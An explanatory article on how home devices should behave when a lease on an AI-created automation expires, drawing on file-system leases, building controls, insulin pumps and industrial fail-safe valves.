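# What should happen physically when an AI-created automation's lease expires

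## What is left running when an AI-created automation's lease ends?

A home automation is a stored rule or schedule that sends commands to devices without a person acting each time. It may turn on a heater at six in the morning, lock the front door at night or open a garden valve at dawn. Until recently, people built these rules by picking triggers and actions from menus. AI assistants now write them from a sentence of ordinary speech, and the rules keep running long after the conversation ends. One safeguard against rules that outlive their purpose is a lease, which ends the automation's authority after a set time unless somebody renews it.

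After an automation's rule is deleted, the building it controlled still has a temperature, a door that is locked or unlocked, and water that is running or off. A device's expiry state is the condition it should be in once the lease has ended. Someone has to choose that state, because a time limit alone doesn't specify one.

### Assistants that write household rules

Homey, which makes hubs for controlling household devices, lets ChatGPT create and update automations called Flows. Homey's *Flow*, a page for developers, describes a Flow as a set of cards in three columns: "when" for the trigger, "and" for any conditions, and "then" for the actions that follow. Users used to have to search through the available cards themselves, but they can now describe what they want and have ChatGPT help turn it into a Flow. Claude and other AI agents can do the same through the Model Context Protocol, a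 common standard that lets AI apps use other software.

Google has a similar tool, Help me create, in its Google Home app. The user types or speaks a request, Google's Gemini for Home drafts the automation, and the user can edit the draft before saving it. One sample request is "In the evening, lock all doors." Another turns off the lights and television at 11 pm and sets the temperature to 68 degrees. Only adult administrators of the home can create these automations, but the automations can affect every device and person in the household. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* lists actions for thermostat settings, window blinds, plugs and smart locks, including locking a door but not unlocking one.

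Home Assistant, an open-source program that people run on their own computers, made a similar change in its October release. In *2026.10*, Frenck (2026) announced that one click now turns on a server through which Claude, ChatGPT or Cursor can connect to the home. New setups expose everything Home Assistant offers, and only administrator accounts can connect. According to Home Assistant's manual page for the server, *Model Context Protocol*, the tools available to administrators can "perform any action".

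An unofficial add-on called ha-mcp goes further and lets a language model modify the automations themselves. In an example from its announcement on the Home Assistant forum, *Brand New Claude.ai & ChatGPT integration (ha-mcp)*, a user asks to pause the evening music automation for three days. The model disables the automation and adds a second one to turn it back on later. The second automation acts as a kind of time limit on the pause, and if it fails, the music automation stays off.

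Homey says an assistant can build elaborate automations, including Advanced Flows. A customer on its forum, in a thread titled *Email*, complained that ChatGPT could produce only extremely basic Flows and could not handle tasks that involved any real logic. The disagreement matters little here, because expiry is an issue even for a rule as basic as "heater on at six, off at eight".

### Leases on files

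The lease comes from the design of shared file systems. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. A local copy saves a trip across the network, but it goes stale if someone changes the original. The server therefore grants a lease with the file, so that for a stated term nobody may change the original unless the leaseholder agrees. If the leaseholder crashes or drops off the network, the server waits until the term runs out and then allows the change. Without a time limit, it might wait forever.

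In their example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program with a lease of 10 seconds. If the user runs the program again 5 seconds later, the workstation uses its own copy without contacting the server. After the 10 seconds are over, the workstation has to check with the server before using its copy again, extend the lease, and fetch a new version if there is one. Nothing else changes when the lease expires, so the copy stays on the workstation and the original stays on the server.

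Their arithmetic shows how cheap a lapse is in this setting. Suppose that N workstations each read a file R times a second. With no lease, every read costs a request and a reply, so the server handles 2NR messages a second. With a lease of effective length t, one request covers the read that prompted it and the Rt further reads expected during the term, and the load drops to

2NR / (1 + Rt).

(This leaves out the messages needed to get approval when somebody changes a shared file.) Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864 on their own system. For a 10-second term, the divisor is about 9.6, so traffic falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. Longer terms reduce traffic only a little more, which is one reason Gray and Cheriton favoured short ones. Letting a lease run out adds one request and one reply.

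The paper's discussion of clocks shows how its leases differ from those in a building. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the workstation may keep using a lease that the server regards as expired, and may then work from stale data. The opposite faults make the workstation give up its lease too soon, which only causes extra traffic. Expiring early is therefore the safe mistake, and a designer in doubt can shorten the term. That habit would be wrong for a rule that keeps water pipes from freezing, because the pipes may burst if the rule lapses a week early in January, while letting it lapse a week late only wastes some fuel.

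### Leases on devices: HearthNet

In *HearthNet*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied leases to household devices that language-model agents control. Their system has a root agent, which takes requests from people over the messaging app Telegram, and two manager agents under it. One manager handles devices connected to Home Assistant; the other operates apps on an Android phone. A fourth agent keeps a shared record in Git, a tool that stores successive versions of files. The managers can propose actions, but they need a fresh lease from the root agent to carry out each command that changes a device's state.

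Each lease contains seven things:

- the manager that may use it
- the device or class of device
- the permitted operation, with its range of values
- the version of the shared record at the time of the decision
- the version of the policy file under which the root agent decided
- an expiration time
- a justification in plain language, for later audit

An adapter, a small piece of deterministic software, sits between the manager and the device. It rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired, out of scope or bound to an outdated version of the record.

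To test this, the researchers restarted a manager in the middle of a live demonstration, and the manager tried to replay an old command on an old lease. The system rejected 5 out of 5 expired or invalid leases and 5 out of 5 stale commands, with no false rejections. In 95% of cases, checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. Five trials alone could not rule out a failure rate as high as 45% at the usual level of confidence. The result is more trustworthy than that figure suggests, because the check compares stored values and does not depend on a language model's judgement. Still, Zhan and colleagues used a single testbed with four agents and about ten devices, including lights, speakers, a camera and a television. They also assumed that agents may crash but do not cheat.

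HearthNet's leases control whether a new command may pass. None of the seven fields specifies what state the device should be in after the lease expires, and the design does not trigger a command on expiry. This hardly matters for a lamp or a speaker, but a manager could use its lease to turn on a heater, and the lease could then expire with the heater still running. Turning it off is also a change of state, so it needs another lease, which only the root agent can issue. If the root agent has crashed, the remaining agents have no authorized way to switch the heater off. This follows from the system's published rules, though Zhan and colleagues did not test it.

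A lease on a stored rule would also last longer and cover more commands than HearthNet's leases, which are short-lived and tied to particular commands. A heating schedule might send hundreds of commands under a single lease that lasts all winter, and when that lease expired, the last command would still be in effect.

### The rule stops and the command stays

When the lease expires, the automation stops issuing commands, but its last command stays in effect because nothing has cancelled it.

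A user can ask Google Home for a one-time automation, such as turning on the lights the next time they get home. Google deletes the automation as soon as it starts, but the lights presumably stay on until somebody turns them off, as most people would expect.

A different rule might turn a 2 kW heater on at 06:00 and off at 08:00 through an on/off plug. If the lease ends at 07:00, the heater is on and the 08:00 command to turn it off never comes. It can keep drawing 2 kW, or 48 kWh a day, until a person or its own cut-out turns it off. If the lease ends at 09:00, the heater is already off, and the room stays cold the next morning because the 06:00 command never comes.

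A lease of a whole number of days ends at the same time of day as it began, unless the clocks change in between. If someone asks for the rule at seven in the morning because the kitchen is cold, the lease will end at seven in the morning with the heater on. If they ask at bedtime, they will find the heater off and the kitchen cold a month later. The heater is on for two hours in every 24, but the chance of leaving it running would be one in twelve only if leases ended at random times.

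Doing nothing at expiry is therefore a choice to freeze the device, leaving it in the state set by the automation's last command. The result depends on what time the lease expires.

The result also depends on what the rule was controlling. Through the plug, it controlled the output, meaning what the equipment physically does. If the rule had instead sent a thermostat a setpoint (a target temperature) of 20 °C, the thermostat would keep the room at about 20 °C after the rule ended, cycling the heater on and off as before.

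Splitting a job between two rules adds another way to fail. Frenck notes that automations often come in pairs, such as one that turns the hallway light on when a sensor detects motion and another that turns it off when the motion stops. The October release of Home Assistant makes it easier to merge such a pair. If the two rules stay separate and each has its own lease, the "off" rule can expire before the "on" rule. The heater then comes on at the next 06:00 and stays on, whereas it would have stayed off if both rules had expired overnight.

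Even a single rule can be interrupted partway through. For example, an irrigation rule may open a valve, wait twenty minutes and close the valve again. According to Home Assistant's *Reload automations*, reloading stops the actions of any automation that the user has changed. If software ended a lease by editing the rule and reloading during those twenty minutes, the rule could stop before it closed the valve.

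### When the missing rule was protecting something

A lapsed lease affects winter heating, a nightly lock timer and an irrigation schedule differently. Suppose a heating rule is all that keeps a house above freezing while the family is away in January. If the lease lapses while the heating is on, the heating stays on and wastes fuel, but if it lapses while the heating is off, the house cools until the pipes are at risk of freezing. How quickly that happens depends on the building and the weather.

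The lock timer's failure is harder to notice. The timer locks the front door at 22:00 each night. If its lease ends at 15:00, while the door is unlocked, the door stays unlocked that night unless someone remembers to lock it. If the lease ends at 23:00, the door is already locked and everything seems fine. But the first person to leave in the morning unlocks it, and nothing locks it the following night. Freezing the lock has delayed the problem by one day, because a frozen state lasts only until somebody uses the device.

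An irrigation valve eventually does harm whether it is left open or shut. If a rule opens the valve at 05:00 and closes it at 05:20, the valve is open for 1/72 of the day, so few leases would happen to end while the water was running. A lease that did end then could leave the valve open and flood the bed. Any other lease would end with the valve shut, and the crop would slowly dry out unless it rained.

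A protective automation is one whose absence lets harm happen, such as frost protection or nightly locking. Whether a rule is protective depends on its circumstances. The same heating rule protects nothing in July, and a door that locks itself on closing does not need a timer. A rule's protective role is not always clear from the original request. A person may ask an assistant for a warm kitchen at breakfast and unintentionally get the only rule that keeps the pipes under the sink from freezing. When a pair of rules turns something on and off, the "off" rule is also protective because it limits what the "on" rule can do.

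Exempting protective automations from leases is therefore risky. Someone would have to identify them correctly, and the household would have AI-written rules with no time limit on the devices where a bad rule does the most damage. The useful measure is the time to harm, which is how long after expiry the first serious damage or danger occurs if nobody acts. An open valve may do damage within minutes, an unlocked door becomes a danger on the first night, and a planted bed may last for days without water.

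Besides freezing the device, a designer can have it revert to an earlier state, a value declared in advance, or its baseline, which is the setting or schedule it would follow without the AI-created automation. The system can also notify a person before the lease ends; the notice period is the time between the first warning and the end of the lease. If nobody answers, the system can escalate by passing the warning to another person or triggering a stronger automatic response. The designer still has to decide what the device does until someone responds. If the first warning goes out when the lease ends at 07:00 and the recipient reads it at noon, the heater on the plug will have spent five hours either running without a rule or switched off in an empty house in January.

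## When should the device go back to what it did before?

Reverting is the best choice when the lease expires if somebody keeps the device's baseline up to date and the device can return to it without outside help. A thermostat with a sensible weekly schedule meets both conditions. A garden valve installed only for the AI-written rule may have nothing to return to.

"Going back" can mean several things. Software can save the device's state before the automation changes it and restore it later. It can withdraw the automation's command and let the underlying schedule control the device. Or the original command can include the value the device should move to when time runs out. These may give the same result on the day the rule is created, but their results diverge over the following months.

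### Restoring a saved state

Home Assistant can return devices to their earlier states. While it runs, an automation can take a snapshot of chosen devices and save it as a scene, which is a stored set of device states. The snapshot might record that the hall lamp is off and the thermostat is at 17 °C. Activating the scene later restores both settings. A doorbell rule can use this to flash the hall lights and then restore them.

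The doorbell rule needs its snapshot for only a few seconds, but a lease may last for months. Suppose an assistant creates a heating rule in July and the software saves the current state, "heating off". If the lease ends in January, restoring the snapshot turns the heating off in freezing weather, even though every part of the software has worked correctly. The snapshot recorded that the heating was off in July, but not that it was off only because the weather was warm.

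Overlapping automations cause another problem. Imagine a room that normally stays at 17 °C:

- Automation A saves 17 °C and sets the thermostat to 21 °C.
- Automation B then saves 21 °C and sets it to 19 °C.
- A's lease ends, and the software restores 17 °C while B's lease still has a week to run.
- B's lease ends, and the software restores 21 °C.

The room now stays at 21 °C indefinitely, although both automations are gone. Restoring the old snapshot can also wipe out a person's manual change to the thermostat during the lease.

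The snapshot may also disappear before anyone needs it. When Home Assistant reloads its scene configuration, it discards scenes that automations created while running. This hardly matters for a doorbell rule, but a heating lease that lasts all winter will probably span several reloads and restarts.

Snapshots suit short leases on devices that few people touch, such as the living-room lights during a film. They suit seasonal settings less well, because the saved setting may no longer be right when the lease expires, and nobody chose it with that later date in mind.

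### Releasing the layer underneath

Control systems in large buildings often work without snapshots. Many of their heating, ventilation and lighting controllers communicate through a standard called BACnet, which gives each point that programs can command, such as a setpoint or a fan, 16 priority slots. A program controls the point by writing a value into a slot, and the controller applies the value in the lowest-numbered filled slot. Slot 1 is for manual life-safety commands and slot 8 is for a human operator's override, while routine schedules usually use high-numbered slots.

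A program gives up control by writing NULL, which means "no command", into its slot. If all 16 slots hold NULL, the point takes a value called Relinquish_Default.

Suppose an AI agent has written 21 °C into slot 10 of a heating setpoint. The operator's schedule has 17 °C in slot 15, and the default is 12 °C.

| What has happened | Slot 10 | Slot 15 | Default | Setpoint in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
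| The agent's lease is running | 21 °C | 17 °C | 12 °C | 21 °C |
| The lease ends and software clears slot 10 | NULL | 17 °C | 12 °C | 17 °C |
| The agent stops without clearing slot 10 | 21 °C | 17 °C | 12 °C | 21 °C |
| Software clears slot 10, but the operator's schedule has also gone | NULL | NULL | 12 °C | 12 °C |

Clearing the slot avoids the July problem because the device returns to whatever the operator's schedule contains at that moment, including any changes the operator made during the lease, instead of to an old value. It also handles overlaps. If automation A has slot 10 and automation B has slot 11, B's 19 °C takes effect when A's lease ends, and the schedule's 17 °C takes effect when B's lease ends.

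Overlapping automations still interfere with each other if both use slot 10. A slot holds only one value, so B's command overwrites A's. When A's lease ends, clearing the slot removes B's command too. Giving every AI-written automation the same priority therefore brings back much of the trouble with snapshots.

If the agent crashes, it never clears its slot, and the 21 °C it wrote overrides the operator's schedule until something else clears the slot. The slots have no timers, so something other than the agent has to store the lease's end time and write the NULL that clears the slot. This should preferably be a small program on the building's own controller that keeps running when the agent or the internet connection fails. HearthNet's leases only block new commands, so they would need a similar addition.

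A BACnet schedule has a time limit much like a lease, called the Effective_Period, which is the range of dates when the schedule is active. When the period begins, the schedule calculates its current value and writes it to the points it controls. Outside the period it writes no new values. But clearing a slot also requires a write, and the standard does not clearly require one when the period ends. A heating schedule that ends on 31 March can therefore leave its last setpoint in slot 15 through April. Controllers may differ on this, so an installer should test what a particular model does. A programmer can also make NULL the last entry of each day, so the slot is already empty when the period ends.

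Many home thermostats have a simpler version with two layers. If someone turns the temperature up by hand, the change lasts until the next scheduled period, when the weekly schedule takes over. An AI-written rule could use the same temporary hold. But if the assistant edits the weekly schedule itself, there is no separate layer to return to.

### Declaring the end value in advance

Solar inverters convert the output of solar panels for use on the grid. A network operator may need to limit an inverter's output for a quarter of an hour, and the connection may fail during that time. The SunSpec Alliance, an industry group, publishes a common set of data fields for inverters and batteries that covers this case. Alongside the power limit, there are fields for the value that should replace it, the delay in seconds before that happens, and the time remaining.

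A controller might set an inverter's limit to 60% of maximum power, the reversion value to 100% and the timer to 900 seconds (15 minutes). If the limit is still necessary after ten minutes, the controller renews the timer. If the controller has crashed, the inverter counts down the remaining five minutes and returns to 100%, even if no further message arrives and no program clears the slot.

IEEE 2030.5, a standard that utilities use to send instructions to inverters and batteries, sets the value a device returns to separately from the temporary command. The utility publishes a default control in advance, then sends events that override it, each with a start time and a duration. Event timing can be randomised so that thousands of devices don't all change at once. When an event ends, the device goes back to the default, which the utility can update without rewriting every event.

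In the SunSpec arrangement, the end value declared in the command can go stale, just as a snapshot can. This is not a concern over 900 seconds, but an end value that an assistant chose in November for a lease ending in March is worth checking again before March. A declared value is still better than a snapshot, which holds whatever the thermostat happened to be doing. Somebody chose the declared value as an end value, and an instruction like "When this ends, set the heating to 12 °C" is easy to judge.

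Declaring a fallback value does not determine which value is safe. An SMA solar inverter can have a fallback of 100%, so it returns to full output if the signal limiting its power stops arriving. This protects the owner's income from the panels but puts the grid at risk if the limit is still needed.

EEBUS, a communication standard for home energy equipment, takes the opposite approach for devices such as heat pumps and car chargers. Each device stores a failsafe limit on its power consumption. If the regular messages from the controller stop, the device drops to that limit, for example 4.2 kW, and stays there for a set minimum time unless contact returns. A car may charge more slowly than necessary, but the limit protects the local network from a street full of chargers running at full power. Both fallbacks protect somebody, but they differ in whose risk the designer put first.

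EEBUS also distinguishes between a limit running out and a loss of contact, which a household lease could easily confuse. The controller can give a limit a duration, and if the duration ends while messages are still arriving, the device lifts the limit. The failsafe limit applies only when contact is lost. A lease may likewise end because a person decided the rule was no longer needed and didn't renew it, or because the renewal message could not get through. A more cautious expiry state makes sense when the message could not get through, because nobody has decided that the rule should end.

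### Thirty minutes of insulin

Diabetes care offers an instructive example of reversion, in a setting where a mistake can kill the user. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An insulin pump gives them a slow background supply, called the basal rate, on a schedule they set with their care team. They take larger doses, called boluses, at meals.

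OpenAPS, an open-source project, publishes the design of a program that automatically adjusts an insulin pump's basal rate. The program runs on a computer outside the pump. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor, predicts the user's glucose and, if necessary, sends the pump a temporary basal rate. A similar program called Loop runs as an app. According to LoopKit's *Automated Adjustments*, every temporary rate from Loop lasts 30 minutes, and the app may replace it as often as every five minutes. If the app loses contact with the pump, the last rate expires within 30 minutes and the pump resumes the user's own schedule.

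Besides the time limit, OpenAPS requires each command to be safe if it turns out to be the last one. The program has to pick a temporary rate that gives the user the best chance of staying in a safe range if the rate runs to the end, the normal schedule resumes, and neither the program nor the user does anything more. If new readings show that finishing the temporary rate would overcorrect, the program cancels it early.

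LoopKit gives a worked example. A user's glucose is heading for 200 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), and the target is 100. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, so the dose is

(200 − 100) / 50 = 2 units.

The scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour. Delivering 2 extra units over half an hour takes another 4 units an hour, so Loop sets a temporary rate of 5 units an hour for 30 minutes. If the phone's battery dies just afterwards, the pump still delivers the 2 extra units and then returns to 1 unit an hour.

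Now suppose the pump kept following the last command instead. Over the next half hour it would deliver another 2 extra units, which by the same arithmetic would lower the user's glucose from 100 to zero. The command was correct when Loop sent it, but continuing to follow it would put the user in grave danger long before their glucose reached zero.

Reverting to the schedule isn't always the best response to trouble. In the OpenAPS design, when glucose is below a threshold and not recovering, the program stops the basal supply completely by sending temporary rates of zero, each for 30 minutes, because the schedule would add insulin at the wrong moment. If contact fails during this suspension, the pump will resume the schedule within half an hour even if the user's glucose is still low, as an ordinary pump would. The designers accepted this because a pump that stopped forever would also be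 dangerous.

Limits on the size of each command make the fallback safer. OpenAPS caps temporary rates at the smallest of three values: the pump's own maximum, three times the highest scheduled rate of the day, and four times the current scheduled rate. Someone whose scheduled rate is now 1.0 unit an hour and peaks at 1.2 could receive at most 3.6 units an hour, even if the pump's maximum is 6. The limits are meant to ensure that a person can always counteract a malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrates.

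The original OpenAPS algorithm also cannot give boluses. If a bug makes it send the same temporary rate repeatedly, the pump only runs at that rate slightly longer, whereas repeated boluses would add up, possibly to a lethal dose. The same distinction applies to household devices. Sending a thermostat "20 °C" ten times is harmless, but repeating "two degrees warmer" could overheat the room.

A newer version, oref1, does give very small boluses at mealtimes. Nobody can take a bolus back, so the program first sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back to a safe range even if the user's body stops absorbing the meal. It gives the bolus only after checking that the pump has accepted this setting. If the program fails after that, the pump is already running at the zero rate. After a few hours, when the meal's effect has passed, the program stops giving boluses and returns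 to its older behaviour.

OpenAPS reports thousands of users and millions of hours of experience, and describes its system as safer than standard pump therapy. These are the project's own claims, and because they concern the whole system, they can't show how much of the safety comes from reversion. The arithmetic above is better evidence for reversion, because it shows that a 30-minute limit caps the damage from a lost connection, however good or bad the rest of the program is.

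### A baseline that people look after

The insulin designs depend most on the pump's regular schedule. OpenAPS uses the basal rates and sensitivity settings that patients already maintain for their ordinary treatment, so patients and their care teams have reason to correct them whether or not the program is running. The pump stores the schedule and runs the timer itself, so it can return to the schedule without a phone, a server or an internet connection.

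Household baselines get much less attention. A thermostat may still have the schedule it came with, and an owner who has let an assistant run the heating for three winters may not know what that schedule contains. Reverting to it would be simple and reliable, but the schedule might be wrong for the house. Before choosing reversion, the assistant should find out what the baseline is and show it to the person: "When this ends on 31 March, the thermostat returns to its weekly schedule, which is 17 °C by day and 12 °C at night." If there is no baseline, the assistant should create one then.

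Loop's formula suggests a way to keep people from forgetting the baseline. Loop calculates the temporary rate by adding a correction to the scheduled rate, so an error in the schedule affects what the user receives every day. A heating agent could also work in offsets, such as two degrees above the weekly schedule in the mornings. If the schedule had the wrong hours, the household would notice while the agent was still running. If the agent set absolute temperatures instead, such errors would stay hidden until its lease ended. This idea is an inference from the insulin design, and no household trial has tested it.

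The insulin programs also differ from household leases in what they limit. Loop can keep running for years, but each of its temporary rates lasts at most half an hour. A leased household rule usually has an end date, but its commands have no time limit. A designer could use both limits. If the 06:00 command to the 2 kW heater's plug were "on for two hours" and the plug counted down the time itself, the heater would turn off at 08:00 even if the lease ended at 07:00. The lease could then end at any time of day without leaving the heater on indefinitely.

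Short commands prevent a heater from staying on long after its rule ends, but they don't protect a house that needs heat. If a frost-protection rule's commands all expire within two hours, the house loses that protection within two hours of the rule ending. OpenAPS can use short commands safely because the pump's schedule already supplies the insulin that the user needs to live. The household equivalent would be a minimum temperature set in the thermostat, which the AI-written rule could raise but not remove. The rule could then lapse safely because the house would not depend on it for frost protection.

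The test that OpenAPS applies to each command is also harder to apply over longer periods. A program can estimate someone's glucose half an hour ahead from recent readings, but no assistant can forecast in November how cold the night of 31 January will be. If a lease ends months away, either the baseline has to be safe in the worst weather the building is likely to face, or someone has to check again shortly before the lease ends. Reverting also carries risks unrelated to temperature, such as starting a machine while somebody is working on it.

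### What people expect a rule to undo

Reversion also has to make sense to the people who live with it. No study has asked what people think should happen when a lease ends, but researchers have studied the closely related question of whether people expect a rule's effects to end by themselves.

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, first surveyed 60 people online about when various actions would end. All but one had never used IFTTT, a popular service for making if-then rules. Some actions, such as brewing coffee, finish on their own, while others, such as turning on the lights, last until something reverses them. The triggers were either momentary events or conditions that hold for a while.

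The wording of the trigger changed people's answers about the lights. These are the numbers, out of 60, who thought the lights would not turn off:

| Rule | Lights will not turn off |
|---|---|
| If it turns 10:00 am, turn the lights on | 36 |
| If the doorbell rings, turn the lights on | 31 |
| If it is raining, turn the lights on | 18 |
| If it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm, turn the lights on | 22 |

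On average, 56% expected the lights to stay on after an event, and 33% after a condition such as rain. (One sentence in the paper says the 33% expected the lights to turn off, but the chart and the second study both indicate the opposite.) In a typical event-driven system, the lights would stay on under all four rules.

In the second study, 42 other people built rules in a working interface. One task was to keep a thermostat off as much as possible, but to set it to 72 °F whenever the outside temperature was below 40 °F. Thirty-three participants wrote the rule that turned the heating on, but only six of them also wrote one to turn it off when the weather warmed up. The other 27 participants' systems would have kept heating the house after the first cold spell ended.

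The participants still disagreed about what such rules do after building them. When asked about a rule that turns the lights on at 6:00 pm, 39 of the 42 said the lights would not turn off. When asked about a rule that sets the thermostat to 75 °F if it is snowing, 15 said the thermostat would turn off as soon as the snow stopped, and 27 said it would not.

The participants were paid online workers answering questions about rules they hadn't come up with, and Huang and Cakmak warn that the exact wording probably affected the answers. But the difference between events and conditions appeared in both studies, and it helps in deciding what a device should do when a lease expires. Someone who asks for the lights to come on at six is asking for a change and may expect it to last. A request for a warm spare room while a guest is staying describes a temporary condition, so the person is more likely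 to expect the room to go back to normal afterwards.

It is less clear what "back to normal" means. In the snow question, participants could answer that the thermostat would turn off, but not that it would return to its earlier setting or to a weekly schedule, so the study can't show which kind of reversion people have in mind. A household that wants its old 17 °C back may be unhappy if the thermostat turns off, particularly in winter.

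Commercial products have done little to catch rules that change something and never change it back. In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner examined eight platforms as they stood in January 2019, including Amazon Alexa, Google Home and IFTTT. Two researchers independently checked whether a user could make various mistakes on each platform. One mistake was programming only half of an intended behaviour, such as writing a rule that turns the lights on at 6 pm but forgetting the one that turns them off at midnight. All eight platforms allowed it. They have changed since then, so the result doesn't describe today's versions.

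People also struggle to spot faulty rules by reading them. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019), 153 participants read ready-made rules, half of which contained one of ten kinds of bug. Most kinds of bug made it harder for participants to predict what the rule would do. Asking a user to approve the text of an AI-written rule is therefore a weak safeguard, even when the text is accurate and the user reads it.

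Palekar and colleagues conclude that software can detect a missing reversal but can't safely correct it alone, because only the user knows whether the effect was supposed to last. Huang and Cakmak suggest a prompt that tells the user whether an action will reverse itself and offers to create a second rule to reverse it. An assistant setting up a lease could use the same prompt to settle what happens when the lease expires. After writing a rule that warms the spare room to 21 °C for a fortnight, it could ask whether the heating should then return to the weekly schedule, stay at 21 °C or switch off.

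## When should the device stay as it is?

Some devices have no sensible baseline, and for others returning to it could itself be dangerous, for instance if it closed a garage door with nobody watching. The alternative is to leave the device as it is. Whether that is safe depends mostly on whether the last command was a setpoint or an output.

### A 2 kW heater left on

Suppose a room loses 50 W for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. A lease ends while a 2 kW heater is on, and the heater stays on. The room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, which happens at a difference of

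2,000 W / 50 W per degree = 40 degrees.

On a 10 °C day, the room settles at 50 °C unless the heater's own cut-out trips first. This may take many hours, depending on the building. The frozen command sets no upper limit on the temperature.

Now suppose the last command set a thermostat to 20 °C. Keeping the room 10 degrees warmer than outside takes 500 W, so the thermostat runs the same heater a quarter of the time. In colder weather, it runs the heater for longer. It can hold 20 °C down to an outdoor temperature of −20 °C, when the heater has to run constantly.

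A heater frozen on a 500 W low setting is more deceptive. If it is 10 °C outside when the lease ends, the room sits at 20 °C, exactly as it would with the thermostat. Anyone who checked that day would find nothing wrong, but the room's temperature would then follow the weather:

| Outdoor temperature | Heater frozen at 2 kW | Heater frozen at 500 W | Thermostat frozen at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
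| −10 °C | 30 °C | 0 °C | 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 40 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | 50 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| 20 °C | 60 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

(The figures leave out sunshine, people and other sources of heat.)

It isn't always obvious which kind of command a rule gives. An assistant could write one rule that turns a heater's plug on when a room sensor reads below 19 °C and another that turns it off above 21 °C. This would seem like a thermostat to the household, but the two rules would be regulating the temperature. When their lease ended, the plug would stay on or off, and the room would move toward the temperature it reaches with the heater always on or always off. Where a real thermostat exists, the assistant should send it a setpoint instead.

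### A setting for each output in a factory

Factories face a similar problem when a controller stops or somebody cuts its cable. The controller runs the program, while separate output modules switch the valves, motors and lamps. Each module needs an instruction for what to do when the controller's commands stop.

Siemens' *DQ 8x24VDC/2A HF Digital Output Module (6ES7522-1BF00-0AB0)* (2018) describes a module with eight outputs. If the controller stops or its connection to the module breaks, each output turns off, keeps its last value or turns on, depending on what the installer chose for that output. One module can therefore hold a valve open while it switches off a motor. Beckhoff's *Digital outputs* gives the same three options for a fault on the data cable.

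Some makers also let the installer limit how long the freeze lasts. According to Rockwell Automation's *Device-defined data types (1756-OB16IEFS)*, an output that loses communication can hold its last state indefinitely or for 1, 2, 5 or 10 seconds. If the fault persists after that time, the output goes to a final state, on or off, that the installer chose. An ABB manual reproduced by ManualsLib (2022) describes a similar choice of holding the last value indefinitely or for 5 or 10 seconds.

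Unless an installer chooses otherwise, the Siemens and ABB outputs turn off and Rockwell's go to a preset value. Someone in a factory therefore has to deliberately choose to hold the last value, whereas household automations hold it by default. These industrial defaults don't prove that "off" is safer at home, since engineers can choose and wire factory equipment so that losing power puts it in a safe position.

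Rockwell Automation also separates a fault from a deliberate stop. Its *Configuration Tab 1756-OB16D* describes Program mode, in which the module ignores the controller's outputs and each output turns off, turns on or holds its state. The installer sets this separately from the response to a communications fault, so an output could hold its state while a technician changes the program but turn off if the cable fails. In a household, leaving the device as it is would also make sense when someone chooses to end a rule and is there to see the result.

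### Valves that open, close or stay put

Makers of process-plant valves have had to answer the same question. Often, compressed air pushes the valve one way and a spring pushes it the other, so if the air supply fails, the spring opens or closes the valve, depending on how it was built. Control Global, a trade publication, lists four possible responses to a loss of air or electrical power: close fully, open fully, stay in the last position or continue throttling, which means continuing to adjust the flow. The last two correspond closely to a frozen output and a frozen setpoint.

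The right response for a valve depends on what flows through it. Forbes Marshall's *Control Valve Fail-Safe Modes Explained* recommends valves that fail open for the cooling water around a chemical reactor, because the reaction could run out of control without cooling. A line feeding hazardous chemicals into a vessel calls for a valve that fails closed. Both valves could serve the same reactor, so a plant-wide rule to close every valve, or to hold every valve in its current position, would be wrong for at least one of them.

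A device can also need more equipment to stay in place than to move. For a valve with air on one side and a spring on the other, Emerson's *Implementation of Lock-in-Last Strategy* (2024) specifies an extra switching valve to lock it in place when the air supply fails. According to *Valve failure mode*, valves that use air to push in both directions and have no spring tend to stay in position when the air fails, but some drift in one direction.

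Whether a device stays as it is can also depend on what failed. A Siemens data sheet (2015) describes a positioner, a device that controls the air going to a valve, for valves that use air in both directions. If the air supply fails, the positioner traps the remaining air and holds the valve still, but if the control signal is lost, it sends full pressure to one side and vents the other, which drives the valve to one end of its travel. An installer who tested only the loss of air might wrongly conclude that the valve always stays still. Someone should likewise check what a household device does after a lapsed rule, a lost connection and a power cut, since the answers may differ.

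### A thermostat without a schedule

According to Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*, a Nest thermostat stays at the last set temperature if someone clears its schedule and doesn't create another. It then works like an ordinary thermostat with no program.

This matters if an assistant has written its rule into the weekly schedule. Software might end the lease by clearing the schedule, and the temperature set at that moment would then apply day and night. Suppose the schedule was 21 °C from 06:00 to 08:00 and 16 °C for the rest of the day. If the software cleared it at 07:00, the thermostat would stay at 21 °C. On a 10 °C day, the room in the earlier example would use about 13 kWh of heat instead of about 8. (This ignores the time the room takes to warm and cool.) If the software cleared the schedule at noon, the room would be at 16 °C at breakfast. Both results are annoying,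 but much less serious than a 2 kW heater stuck on, which would use 48 kWh a day.

The thermostat may still change its temperature after someone clears the schedule. Google notes that, with presence sensing enabled, it can switch to its Eco Temperatures when everybody seems to have left, which could save heat. An assistant therefore needs to check what else can control the thermostat before promising that "the heating will stay at 21 °C".

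### Beds that nobody could adjust

Eight Sleep makes a heating and cooling mattress cover called the Pod, and a base that raises and lowers the bed. On 20 October 2025, a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs servers for many companies, left Eight Sleep's customers unable to control their beds. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that some beds were blasting heat and others were stuck in a sitting position. One woman had to unplug hers.

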